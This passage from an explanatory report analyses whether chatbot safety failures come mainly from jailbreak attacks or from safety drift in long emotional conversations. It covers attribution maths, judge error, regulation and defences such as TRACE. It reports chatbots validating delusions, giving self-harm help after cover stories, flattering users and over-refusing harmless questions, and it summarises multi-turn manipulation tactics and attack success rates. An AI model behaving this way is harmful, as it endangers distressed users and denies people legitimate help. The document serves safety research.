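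The product will be too high if the test prompts are harder than what people usually write, so failure rates from the difficult mental-health tests can't go straight into the formula.

### Replies, conversations, users or harm

The share also depends on the unit. This table continues the invented example.

| What is counted | From attacks | From emotional conversations | Attack share |
|---|---|---|---|
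| Conversations with a failure | 600 | 300 | 67% |
| Unsafe replies | 600 | 3,000 | 17% |
| Users who received an unsafe reply | 100 | 250 | 29% |
| People harmed | 30 | 60 | 33% |

The second row assumes that an attacker leaves after one unsafe reply, while an emotional conversation that goes wrong contains ten. The third assumes that 100 persistent people carried out all the successful attacks. The last assumes that 5% of successful attacks and 20% of failed emotional conversations each harm one person.

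The share of failures due to attacks is least stable when measured by the number of people harmed. If one of the 30 harmful attacks produced a scam that reached 1,000 victims, the attack share would rise from 33% to 94%. A small sample of conversations would probably miss that attack.

The frequency and the failure rate must use the same unit. OpenAI's estimate that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of suicidal planning can't be multiplied by a failure rate per reply, because it doesn't include the number of replies those users received.

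### The share of erosion

Some failures happen at the first reply, so they aren't erosion. To find the share of erosion that comes from attacks, replace each failure rate with its increase since the start of the conversation:

erosion share = (f_a × e_a) / (f_a × e_a + f_o × e_o)

Here e is each group's erosion between turn 2 and a later turn, measured for single replies.

Suppose all 2,000 attacks and all 30,000 emotional conversations reach turn 50, where 30% of replies in the attacks and 1% in the emotional conversations are unsafe. At turn 2, the rates were 20% for attacks, because many attackers' first request worked, and 0.1% for emotional conversations. Erosion, the rise since turn 2, accounts for 200 of the unsafe replies at turn 50 in the attacks (10% of 2,000) and 270 in the emotional conversations (0.9% of 30,000). Attacks therefore cause 67% of the unsafe replies at that turn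 (600 of 900) but only 43% of those due to erosion (200 of 470).

The subtraction would matter much less for the small open models that Salmani and Lewis attacked, because nearly all of those models' first replies were safe.

### Failures that need both causes

The formula puts every conversation in one group or the other, but some failures depend on both. According to his family, Adam Raine was a distressed user who got past a refusal with a one-sentence cover story. He would have had no reason to ask if he had not been distressed, but the chatbot might have kept refusing without the cover story.

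Suppose that, of 900 failures, 500 needed only an attack, 200 needed only drift and 200 needed both. Preventing all attacks would avoid 700 failures, or 78%. Preventing all drift would avoid 400, or 44%. Both figures are correct, and they add up to 122% because each includes the 200 failures that needed both causes.

Medical researchers often get totals above 100% when they add up the shares of a disease due to different causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* cites estimates of the share of oesophageal cancer deaths due to each of five risk factors, including smoking (39.1%) and alcohol (31.8%). The five shares add up to 115.8%, because a death that required both smoking and drinking counts towards both shares.

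Levine (2006) argues in *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?* that better data can't fix the main weakness of such shares, and that researchers also have to say what intervention would remove the cause. For example, a filter for known jailbreaks would stop some of the 700 failures that involve an attack, but probably not those that began with a user simply lying about writing a novel.

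### Judge error when failures are rare

When unsafe replies are rare, even an accurate judge model produces mostly false alarms.

Suppose 0.02% of replies are unsafe, and the judge catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.05% of the safe ones. In a million replies, it would flag 180 of the 200 unsafe ones and about 500 of the 999,800 safe ones. Only about 26% of those roughly 680 flags would be correct. Counting every flag as a failure would give a failure rate of 0.068%, more than three times the true rate.

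The Rogan-Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978, corrects for this:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that the judge flags, here 0.9. Specificity is the share of safe replies that it correctly leaves alone, here 0.9995. The top of the fraction removes the expected false alarms, and the bottom mainly makes up for the unsafe replies that the judge missed:

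(0.00068 + 0.9995 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.9995 − 1) = 0.00018 / 0.8995 ≈ 0.0002

This correction recovers the true rate of 0.02%, but only if the judge's error rates are known very precisely. If the judge wrongly flagged 0.05% of safe replies but the researchers believed the figure was 0.07%, the formula would give a rate below zero.

A medical example in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), has the same weakness. A rapid HIV test was positive for 5.3% of 225 pregnant women in East Africa, and the correction lowered this to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from zero to nearly 10%. Most of this uncertainty was because the data used to check the test included only 32 people without HIV.

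*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a language model does the judging and about 200 human-labelled answers are enough to estimate a model's accuracy to within about 5 percentage points. That margin is useful for a test that a model often fails, but far too coarse for a rate of 0.02%. To measure a false-alarm rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points, people would have to label roughly 200,000 safe replies.

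The published rates for ChatGPT could have the same problem. Williams and colleagues report the share of replies that their judge flagged, and they acknowledge that the judge may be imperfect. For GPT-5.4, the judge flagged 3.7 replies per 100,000 as unsafe help with self-harm. A judge that wrongly flagged one safe reply in 27,000 would produce the same figure even if no replies were unsafe.

The correction also can't recover failures if the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of chatbots that handle transactions, describes a judge that found about a fifth of the defects. In one batch it raised no flags, although human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

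### One judge, two kinds of conversation

Judge errors can distort the attack share even when the judge is equally accurate for both groups. In the earlier example of 2,000 attacks and 30,000 emotional conversations, a judge that catches 90% of the failed conversations and wrongly flags 2% of the others would flag 568 attacks and 864 emotional conversations. The attack share would appear to be 40% instead of 67%, because the larger group produces far more false alarms.

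The judge may also be less accurate for vulnerable users. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025), a judge model rated health and financial advice on a scale from 1 to 7. Advice to highly vulnerable users averaged about 5 (safe) when the judge had no information about the user, and about 3 (somewhat unsafe) when it was given the user's circumstances. The researchers didn't check the ratings against a large set of expert ratings, but the gap suggests that a judge without this information would miss many failures with vulnerable users.

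If the judge caught 90% of the failed attacks on users' behalf and 45% of the failed emotional conversations, with no false alarms, attacks would seem to cause 80% of failures.

That is, it would flag 540 of the 600 attacks that got an unsafe reply, and 135 of the 300 emotional conversations that went wrong. Correcting both counts for a sensitivity of 90% would leave the share of failures due to attacks at 80%, because both would rise by the same proportion.

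Edwards and colleagues therefore recommend a separate correction for each group whenever the error rates differ. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models' exam answers and found that correcting both with the same error rates produced a confident result that favoured the wrong model. Attacks and ordinary conversations probably differ from each other at least as much as two models' answers do.

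### Reading the flagged replies

Having people check the flagged replies is more direct and avoids much of this. In the example with a million replies, they could read all 680 flagged ones and confirm 180 as unsafe. Dividing 180 by the judge's sensitivity of 0.9 gives the true number, 200, without using the false-alarm rate.

The same readers could record whether each confirmed failure followed an attempt to get past a refusal. This would give the share of failures due to attacks without requiring a count of unsuccessful attacks. If 40 of 100 failures were clearly due to attacks, 35 were clearly due to drift and the readers couldn't classify the other 25, the share would be between 40% and 65%.

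OpenAI could already estimate this share from the GPT-5.4 sample. It contains about 26 replies flagged for unsafe help with self-harm, few enough to read in a day. The margin of error would be about plus or minus 20 percentage points, but a larger sample would reduce it. The estimate would still depend on the judge detecting failures from attacks and from drift equally well, and on the sample including the attackers.

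### Which failures get recorded

Different sources overrepresent different causes. Published tests have mostly covered attacks and other harms that testers can define in advance. Of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 170 tested predefined risks, such as bias or known jailbreaks. Only five were in the group that includes unequal harm to vulnerable people. Kempermann and colleagues similarly describe tests of users' welfare as underdeveloped. Someone who relied on these benchmarks would find many failure rates for attacks but few for drift, and might wrongly treat the missing rates as zero.

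News reports and lawsuits, by contrast, tend to cover drift more than attacks. Salmani and Lewis describe the evidence of real-world harm as largely legal, journalistic or qualitative, and the cases they cite involve people in distress or seeking support. *DelusionEval* cites press reports of delusions, lawsuits over GPT-4o and five hearings in the US Congress in 2025. Attacks may be underreported in these sources because the victim of a scam message usually doesn't know that a chatbot wrote it, while a bereaved family may have the transcript and a reason to sue.

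Choosing conversations because they went wrong also inflates the failure rate. In the transcripts selected for *DelusionEval*, 86.2% of the original replies were delusional. When GPT-4o answered the same messages again, the figure was 50.3%. The researchers attribute the difference to their deliberate choice of harmful conversations. Some of it may also be because GPT-4o wrote only about 64% of the original replies and the rerun included less of the earlier conversation.

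Records of detected attacks have another bias, because the most successful attackers may be the hardest to notice. In the long conversations Salmani and Lewis studied, a safety classifier passed about half or more of the hostile user's later messages, so a filter that read only the latest message would have missed many of them. Suppose a company detects 80% of the 1,400 unsuccessful attacks in the example but only 30% of the 600 successful ones. It would know of 180 successful attacks and would put attacks' share of failures at 38% instead of 67%.

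These biases don't reliably cancel out. A researcher who took the failure rate for attacks from a benchmark and the rate for drift from lawsuits would overstate both, by unknown and probably different amounts.

### Crossing hostile and ordinary users with short and long conversations

The comparison of hostile and ordinary users proposed earlier could be extended to show how much hostility and conversation length each contribute to the failure rates. It would need four groups of conversations, with a short history (such as 4 messages) and a long one (such as 100) for each kind of user. Every conversation would end with the same test message.

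The hostile user would argue with refusals and the ordinary user would accept them. People would check a sample of the judge's labels in each group. The table gives invented failure rates for some possible results.

| Ordinary, short | Ordinary, long | Hostile, short | Hostile, long | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 30% | 30% | Attacks work early, and length adds nothing |
| 2% | 20% | 2% | 20% | Long conversations weaken safety whoever the user is |
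| 2% | 2% | 5% | 40% | Only sustained attacks cause erosion |
| 2% | 20% | 20% | 38% | Hostility and length add separate risks |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 60% | Hostility makes erosion worse |
| 2% | 20% | 5% | 5% | Ordinary conversations drift, while hostility keeps the model cautious |

In the fourth row, both rates rise by 18 points, so hostility causes no extra erosion. In the fifth row, hostility adds 55 − 18 = 37 points.

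"Length" here includes everything in the longer history, so isolating the effect of word count would require a third kind of history, made of harmless padding.

In *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries*, Kouzy, Vinjamuri and colleagues (2026) used a similar design without hostile users. They asked 14 models five questions about a cancer treatment, either in one conversation or in five separate chats. The supposed patient's views either agreed with the medical evidence or went against it, for instance by promoting an unproven remedy. A judge scored the five answers together.

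| Patient's view | Unsafe, separate chats | Unsafe, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Against the evidence | 21.2% | 8.1% |
| In line with the evidence | 8.2% | 2.2% |

The longer format was safer for both kinds of patient. Nearly all the serious failures involved the final request, to write promotional material for a blog. In the single conversation, the model had often just explained what was wrong with the treatment, and staying consistent with that answer may have helped it refuse. Earlier replies can therefore protect users as well as mislead them. But the conversation had only five exchanges, and many of the models were already old when the study appeared.

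The choice of scale also matters. In percentage points, the longer format helped patients who went against the evidence about twice as much as the others (13.1 points against 6.0). In odds, the reduction was about two-thirds for them and three-quarters for the others, and the researchers found no significant difference. Anyone running the full experiment should choose the scale beforehand. Percentage points are better for estimating the attack share because they convert directly into numbers of failures.

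*Lost in Delusion* (2026) gives an example of how to match conversations by content. It compared delusional conversations with others that had the same rising distress but no delusion. When open-source models validated the user's feelings, 73–81% of those replies were unsafe in the delusional conversations, compared with 28–38% in the matched ones. Researchers could match hostile conversations with ordinary ones in the same way.

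*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026), another version of the nine-chatbot audit described earlier, adds psychologically healthy simulated users with the same six aims as the vulnerable ones. The chatbots' replies to the healthy users were less concerning. In this version, a reply's position in the conversation accounts for about 7% of the variation in safety after allowing for other factors, compared with the 0.2% implied by the other version's figures. But the simulated users still had instructions to provoke failures, and conversations stopped once they succeeded, so the audit can't separate the effects of hostility from those of distress or conversation length.

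The full experiment would be affordable. If failure rates were around 20%, about 500 independent conversations in each of the four groups would usually be enough to detect a 10-point difference in erosion between hostile and ordinary users. Salmani and Lewis ran 2,500 long conversations for each model and request. The experiment would supply the failure rates for the formula, but the companies that can see the traffic would still have to supply the number of attacks.

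## What should developers and regulators do differently depending on the answer?

If most failures come from attacks, developers should concentrate on the weakest point in their defences. If most come from drift, they should lower the average failure rate, especially among people at risk. But the share of failures due to attacks isn't enough to decide how to divide the money. Preventing a rare attack can deserve most of the effort if a single success could kill many people. For self-harm, protecting distressed users should come first even if attackers obtain most of the unsafe replies.

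### Two threat models

Suppose a model has 100 weaknesses that ordinary users run into equally often, and the developer repairs 99 of them. Failures from drift fall by 99%. But a skilled attacker will look for the remaining weakness, and once they post it online, people with no skill can use it too. The repairs make the search longer, but they may not stop anyone who keeps looking.

To plan for attackers, a developer therefore needs to know whether anyone can succeed, how much work it takes and what they could do with the result. For drift, the expected harm is a simple product:

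harm from drift = conversations × failure rate × average harm per failure

Reducing any of these three numbers reduces the harm in proportion. An age limit, for example, reduces the number of conversations with children without making the model safer. Anthropic requires users of Claude's website to affirm that they are 18 or over, and closes accounts it confirms belong to minors.

An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. If vulnerable users account for 1% of conversations, and the chatbot fails in 5% of those but 0.01% of the rest, the overall failure rate is only about 0.06%.

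The harm one failure can do matters as much as the number of failures. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon may need to get past the safeguards only once, and nobody can undo the result. A developer could reasonably spend more on preventing that one failure than on preventing a much more common one that does little damage.

For self-harm, the reasoning is reversed. Suppose 90% of unsafe self-harm replies go to curious testers and 10% to people thinking about suicide. The testers have shown that the safeguard is weak, but nearly all the harm falls on the 10%. Those people are unlikely to use a sophisticated jailbreak, so the developer should first make sure the safeguard withstands pleading, repetition and one-sentence excuses.

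### California's laws on companion chatbots

Lawmakers have divided the problem in a similar way. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, mainly concerns harm to the user. It covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as systems that can respond in a human-like way, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. In *Adam's Law*, an analysis for the law firm ZwillGen, Eichen and Leong (2026) conclude that this definition probably includes some general-purpose chatbots as well as apps sold as companions.

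Companies that offer such chatbots must have a procedure to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. The law doesn't mention jailbreaks, and this duty has no exception for users who lie about their reasons. Anyone injured because a company broke the law can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

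When a company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them at least every three hours to take a break. An adult in California who used a chatbot as heavily as Allan Brooks did, about 14 hours a day on average, would get no reminder under this rule.

From July 2027, companies must report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. This number won't measure how well the chatbots responded. A high count could mean that many users were in crisis, or that a chatbot kept giving one person the same referral while continuing a dangerous conversation. ChatGPT's referrals to Adam Raine could have added more than 100 to such a count. It would be more useful to report what share of replies to people who had expressed suicidal thoughts were unsafe, both early and late in their conversations.

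On 10 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a second law, the California Legislature's *SB 1119* (2026), known as Adam's Law. It replaces the 2025 rules for minors with much more detailed ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its requirements start on 1 July 2027.

National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements* describes the state's new rules for companion chatbots. Companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. By default, a child will be able to use a chatbot for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from telling a child that it is sentient, expressing romantic interest, encouraging emotional reliance or using excessive flattery. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation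 and up to $15,000 for an intentional one.

Moore and colleagues found several of these behaviours in the logs of harmed users, so the law addresses known features of drift. But adults get these protections only if a company chooses to apply them to everyone. The rules barely cover attempts to defeat safeguards, apart from requiring measures to stop a chatbot from helping a child get around parental controls.

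### The EU code of practice

The rules for the most advanced AI models in the European Union's AI Act give much more attention to attackers than to unintended drift. Companies can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with these rules. According to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign.

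That chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's dangerous abilities as the people who might misuse it. The version on the AI Act Documents website, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", such as jailbreaking.

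The code also lists "asymmetric impact", where a few people or events could cause disproportionate harm, among the features that can contribute to a systemic risk. This is the main argument for spending heavily on defenses against attacks even when attacks cause few of the failures.

Drift fits the code less easily. The closest match is harmful manipulation, whose definition mentions multi-turn interactions. But that definition is about strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers, which doesn't describe a chatbot that agrees too readily with one lonely user.

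Public mental health appears in a longer list of examples that signatories must draw on when they look for other risks. A company could still argue that drift falls outside the code, because a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Reinforcing delusions isn't specific to those models, since GPT-4o did it about three times as often as the newer GPT-5.4 in the replayed conversations described earlier.

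The rules on reporting serious incidents treat attacks and drift more equally. A signatory has 10 days to report a death after learning that its model was involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's mental or physical health. It must later analyse the cause, including the inputs to the model and any circumvention of safeguards. If the EU's AI Office published totals from these analyses, those totals could show how many of the worst cases involved an attempt to defeat a safeguard.

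The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, some of them about safety, security and the monitoring of models after release. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November. Regulators could similarly request the number of attempted jailbreaks, the main missing figure needed to calculate the attack share.

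Since August, chatbots in the EU have also had to tell users they are automated systems, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). This may help people who think they are talking to a person, but it would have done little for James, who knew ChatGPT was software and believed it had come alive.

### Measures against attackers

A developer can train a model on examples of attacks, usually paired with the safe replies it should have given, which is called adversarial training. A developer can also block dangerous material with a classifier.

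*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) compared several defences on one small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, using seven automated multi-turn attack methods and 120 harmful requests. It also included harmless questions about sensitive subjects, because a model that refuses everything would resist every attack but be useless.

The "strongest attack" column shows the success rate of whichever attack method worked best against each defence.

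| Defence | Average attack success | Strongest attack | Harmless questions answered in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.9% | 98.3% | 93.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 (classifier) | 55.1% | 94.2% | 90.3% |
| NBF (filter that follows the conversation) | 50.6% | 87.4% | 87.5% |
| X-Guard (adversarial training) | 44.4% | 79.2% | 87.5% |
| Self-Reminder (extra instructions) | 44.0% | 71.7% | 61.1% |
| Red-Queen-Guard (adversarial training) | 37.5% | 80.0% | 78.8% |
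| STAIR (training to reason about safety) | 31.4% | 69.2% | 53.1% |

The averages overstate how well these defences would work against an attacker who can choose a method. NBF held two of the attacks to a 7.5% success rate, but another succeeded 87.4% of the time. An attacker who knew this would use that one, and NBF would be only slightly better than no defence.

STAIR had the lowest average attack success in the table, but it fully answered only about half of the harmless questions. Adversarial training left the model able to fully answer more of them. These results come from one small model, and the researchers tested the other defences as competitors to their own, so the results don't show how well a large company's safeguards work.

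OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that new training techniques made GPT-6 Astra significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including in longer interactions. The company also checks that jailbreaks from earlier testing no longer work. It made many other changes between the two models, so the improvement doesn't show how much any single technique helped.

OpenAI also trained Astra to be more cautious with users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk, refusing them a broader range of requests that could have a harmless or harmful purpose. The overview gives no figures for how often the company flags the wrong people, which could matter a lot.

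Suppose 1,000 of a million users are attackers. A system that flags 80% of them and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 800 attackers and 9,990 other people. If flagged users face stricter rules, more than nine out of ten of the people affected will have done nothing wrong. That may be acceptable if the rules affect only requests that few people need to make, such as detailed questions about dangerous viruses. It would be much harder to justify if they affected questions about medication or abusive partners.

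### Measures that protect users

The clearest improvement in how chatbots respond to distressed users followed OpenAI's work with more than 170 mental health experts, whose advice the company used in a 3 October 2025 update to ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the updated model with the 15 August version. The table shows the share of replies that broke OpenAI's policies.

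| Test | August | October | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 72.7% | 7.4% | 90% |
| Emotional reliance | 49.3% | 2.4% | 95% |
| Self-harm intent | 12.6% | 6.7% | 47% |
| Self-harm instructions | 19.5% | 11.0% | 44% |
| Jailbreaks about non-violent crime | 7.4% | 4.3% | 42% |
| Jailbreaks about violence | 5.8% | 3.2% | 45% |

The first two tests put the August version at a disadvantage. The company had no comparison model that received the same update without the experts' advice, so it is unclear how much the advice contributed.

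The jailbreak results improved too, which suggests that a developer can make a model respond better to distressed people without making it easier to trick. But OpenAI tested jailbreak resistance by inserting known jailbreaks into existing prompts. An attacker who adapts to the model's replies might have succeeded more often.

Crisis banners work separately from the model's replies. On Claude's website, a classifier triggers them when it detects possible suicidal thoughts or fiction about suicide or self-harm. A user who claims to be writing a novel may therefore see a helpline number even if the model responds as if the claim is true. The banner directs people to services in more than 170 countries, but Anthropic doesn't report how many people contact them or whether the banner makes users safer. Slingshot AI's audit of Ash is similarly limited because it measured whether users received crisis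 resources, but not what happened to them afterwards.

Break reminders have even less evidence supporting them. None of the studies of long conversations described earlier measured their effect. A reminder might help someone who has lost track of time, but it may not persuade a person who believes that the fate of the world depends on them. It may also come too late. Salmani and Lewis saw most of the fall in safety over six replies, which could take only a few minutes. Adam's Law requires companies to test whether children and parents can find and use its safety features, but a feature that is easy to use may still not reduce harm. A company could learn more by randomly assigning users different reminder intervals and comparing how often their later conversations became unsafe.

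There are also no published figures for the benefit of OpenAI's safety context system, which carries warning signs from one conversation to the next. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at handling serious risks that emerge from the wider context, but the overview doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the system.

Carrying information between conversations may conflict with Adam's Law, which protects children by turning off a chatbot's persistent memory by default, with some exceptions for those aged 16 or over. This could stop a companion persona from continuing from one chat to the next, as personas did in some of the Stanford logs, but it could also leave a chatbot with no record that a child talked about suicide the day before. The law lets companies use children's data where necessary for safety, but it is unclear from the published summaries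 whether a stored warning would count as memory. Regulators could allow a short safety record while keeping the rest of the memory off by default.

### When suspicion and warmth conflict

Measures against attackers can harm distressed users. If a chatbot treats repeated questions and sudden emotional appeals as signs of manipulation, it may respond coldly or refuse to continue just when someone has found the courage to say what is wrong. That person may then stop asking for help, or hide their distress in the next conversation. If the company closed the account, it would also lose the chance to show a banner or contact someone the user trusts.

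If a warm chatbot reveals more whenever a user sounds desperate, attackers will pretend to be desperate, as the invented user who wanted to track Daniel may have done. Warmth can also make a model less willing to disagree, as Anthropic found when it compared Opus 4.5 with the more argumentative Haiku 4.5.

Part of this conflict disappears if developers separate the tone of a reply from the information in it. A chatbot can treat a user's suffering as real and respond kindly without giving them a method of suicide. The safe reply to that request is almost the same whether the user is a suicidal person, a curious tester or a dishonest novelist, so the chatbot doesn't need to accuse anyone of lying.

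The choice is harder when an honest user needs the dangerous information. A nurse may need to know the toxic dose of a drug, and someone fleeing an abusive partner may need to know how phone tracking works. Refusing everyone would protect some people but endanger others. Developers can sometimes offer a partial answer, such as how to detect tracking on one's own phone, but safe and dangerous information will not always be so easy to separate.

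In Anthropic's tests of single requests, Opus 4.5 refused only 0.075% of harmless ones on subjects such as suicide prevention research, and responded well to nearly all the dangerous ones. It did worse when the risk emerged gradually, which is also when it is hardest to tell a distressed user from an attacker.

### TRACE

In August 2026, Miah and colleagues proposed TRACE, a method that makes a model consider both an innocent and a hostile explanation of the conversation before each reply. The model first checks the conversation for 11 signs of manipulation, such as claiming authority, escalating gradually or splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts. It then writes a case for each explanation and rates how plausible each one is from 1 to 10.

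It uses these to score the conversation's risk from 1 to 5. It answers in full at 1 or 2, gives a more limited answer at 3, and refuses at 4 or 5. If the conversation about Daniel scored 3, it could offer to help secure the user's own accounts without giving any instructions for tracking him.

The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B to do this using 4,000 attacks, 2,400 ordinary conversations and 600 sensitive but harmless ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the reasoning for the training examples. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the risk scores, the detection of manipulation and the match between the model's reasoning and its reply. They penalized the model twice as much for scoring a risk one point too low as for scoring it one point too high.

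With TRACE, the average attack success rate was 14.5%, compared with 74.9% for the undefended model and 31.4% for STAIR, the best of the other defences. The strongest of the seven attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time. Two attack methods absent from the training data succeeded 20.0% and 19.2% of the time, so the model's resistance extended beyond the attacks it was trained on. TRACE worked about as well on another small model, Qwen3-8B, where it reduced the average from 77.0% to 13.8%.

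A persistent attacker could still get past TRACE. In a separate test with single-message jailbreaks, the attacker succeeded on 11.7% of requests within three attempts and 38.3% within ten, compared with 90.8% within ten attempts without TRACE. Miah and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knew the list of manipulation signs could write messages that avoid them.

With TRACE, the model fully answered 93.3% of sensitive but harmless questions, compared with 93.0% for the undefended model and 53.1% for STAIR, so its resistance did not come from refusing more harmless questions. But each question was a single message, so the result doesn't show how TRACE would treat a sensitive but harmless conversation that lasted for hours.

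It also doesn't show how TRACE would treat someone in crisis. TRACE's 11 signs of manipulation include emotional pressure (such as expressing distress or urgency), building rapport, and using earlier replies to keep pushing after a refusal. A suicidal person who has talked to a chatbot every night and now begs it for an answer could show all three. An attack would then seem more likely, even though none of this behavior came from hostility.

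The risk score may also be unsuitable for a sincere user who is in danger, because it measures whether the user is trying to obtain something harmful and doesn't separately measure whether the user is at risk. An improved version could consider a third explanation, that the user is sincere and at risk, and respond by withholding the harmful information and offering help. Researchers could test this with the vulnerable simulated users that Weilnhammer and colleagues designed, counting both cold refusals and dangerous answers as failures.

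### An invented budget choice

Suppose a company has $2 million to spend over one year and two proposals that would each cost the full amount. One would improve its chatbot's replies to distressed users, and the other would strengthen the model against attackers. The numbers in this example are invented.

The company expects 100,000 conversations with ordinary users to become unsafe, and thinks one in 1,000 of these will seriously harm someone, or 100 people in total. The wellbeing programme would prevent 40% of these failures, protecting 40 people, or 20 per million dollars spent.

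It also expects 10,000 successful attacks, so attacks cause about 9% of all failures. One in 500 successful attacks seriously harms one person, so attacks seriously harm 20 people. The robustness programme would prevent half of the attacks and protect 10 people, or 5 per million dollars. On these figures, the wellbeing programme would protect four times as many people per dollar.

But there is also a small chance, q, that during the year an attacker uses the model to cause a disaster that harms 100,000 people. The robustness programme would halve this chance. The expected number of people it protects is then

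10 + 0.5 × q × 100,000 = 10 + 50,000q

The two programmes are equally good when the chance of a disaster, q, satisfies 10 + 50,000q = 40, which gives q = 0.0006, or about one in 1,700. The company should choose robustness if the chance is higher than that and wellbeing if it is lower.

The next table changes the estimates one at a time.

| Estimates | People protected by wellbeing programme | People protected by robustness programme | Better choice |
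|---|---|---|---|
| Disaster chance of 1 in 10,000 | 40 | 15 | Wellbeing |
| Disaster chance of 1 in 1,000 | 40 | 60 | Robustness |
| Same, with half as many successful attacks | 40 | 55 | Robustness |
| Same, with twice as many successful attacks | 40 | 70 | Robustness |
| Disaster chance of 1 in 1,000, but twice the harm from drift | 80 | 60 | Wellbeing |

The decision changes with the chance of a disaster and with the amount of harm that each drifting conversation causes. You can't estimate either by counting attacks in a sample of conversations. Halving the number of ordinary successful attacks lowers the attack share from about 9% to 5%, and doubling it raises the share to 17%, but the decision stays the same in both cases.

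These are also the hardest estimates to make. A disaster might never have happened before, so the company would have to rely on tests of the model's dangerous abilities and experts' judgment about who might use them. For drift, it would need to know how many people came to harm who would have been safe without a bad reply, and it can't learn that from transcripts alone.

The answer will differ between companies. A small companion app built on a weak model may have almost no chance of contributing to a biological attack, but a large share of its users may be lonely or distressed, so it should put wellbeing first. A company with one of the world's most capable models has to take the risk of disaster seriously, and it can usually afford both programmes. Splitting the money may also do more good than funding only one, if the first million dollars spent on each prevents more harm than the second.

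### Measures that help in both cases

Some measures are worth taking whatever share of failures attacks cause. The most useful is to make a model apply the same standards late in a conversation as at the start. Developers can train and test it on long conversations, including ones in which an earlier reply was unsafe. A model that can recover from its own mistakes gives an attacker less to build on, and it can also stop agreeing with a user whose beliefs have become dangerous. Activation capping may eventually help with both problems, but the evidence that it affects drift still comes from only a few conversations.

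Safeguards should check the whole conversation, since both attackers and suicidal people may reveal their intentions only gradually. They should check for danger to the user as well as danger from the user, so that a warning leads to the right response.

A chatbot can also refuse to provide methods of self-harm, whatever reason the user gives, without having to judge intent. It should respond with sympathy and offer help, because a refusal alone may leave the person without support.

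Companies could also publish the rate of unsafe replies at each point in a conversation and the share of reviewed failures that followed an attempt to get past a refusal, as proposed earlier. Regulators in California could add these figures to the annual reports that begin in 2027, and the EU's AI Office could ask for them when it investigates how companies monitor their models. Developers could use the rates to find where in a conversation their safeguards start to fail, even before anyone knows what share of the failures comes from attacks.
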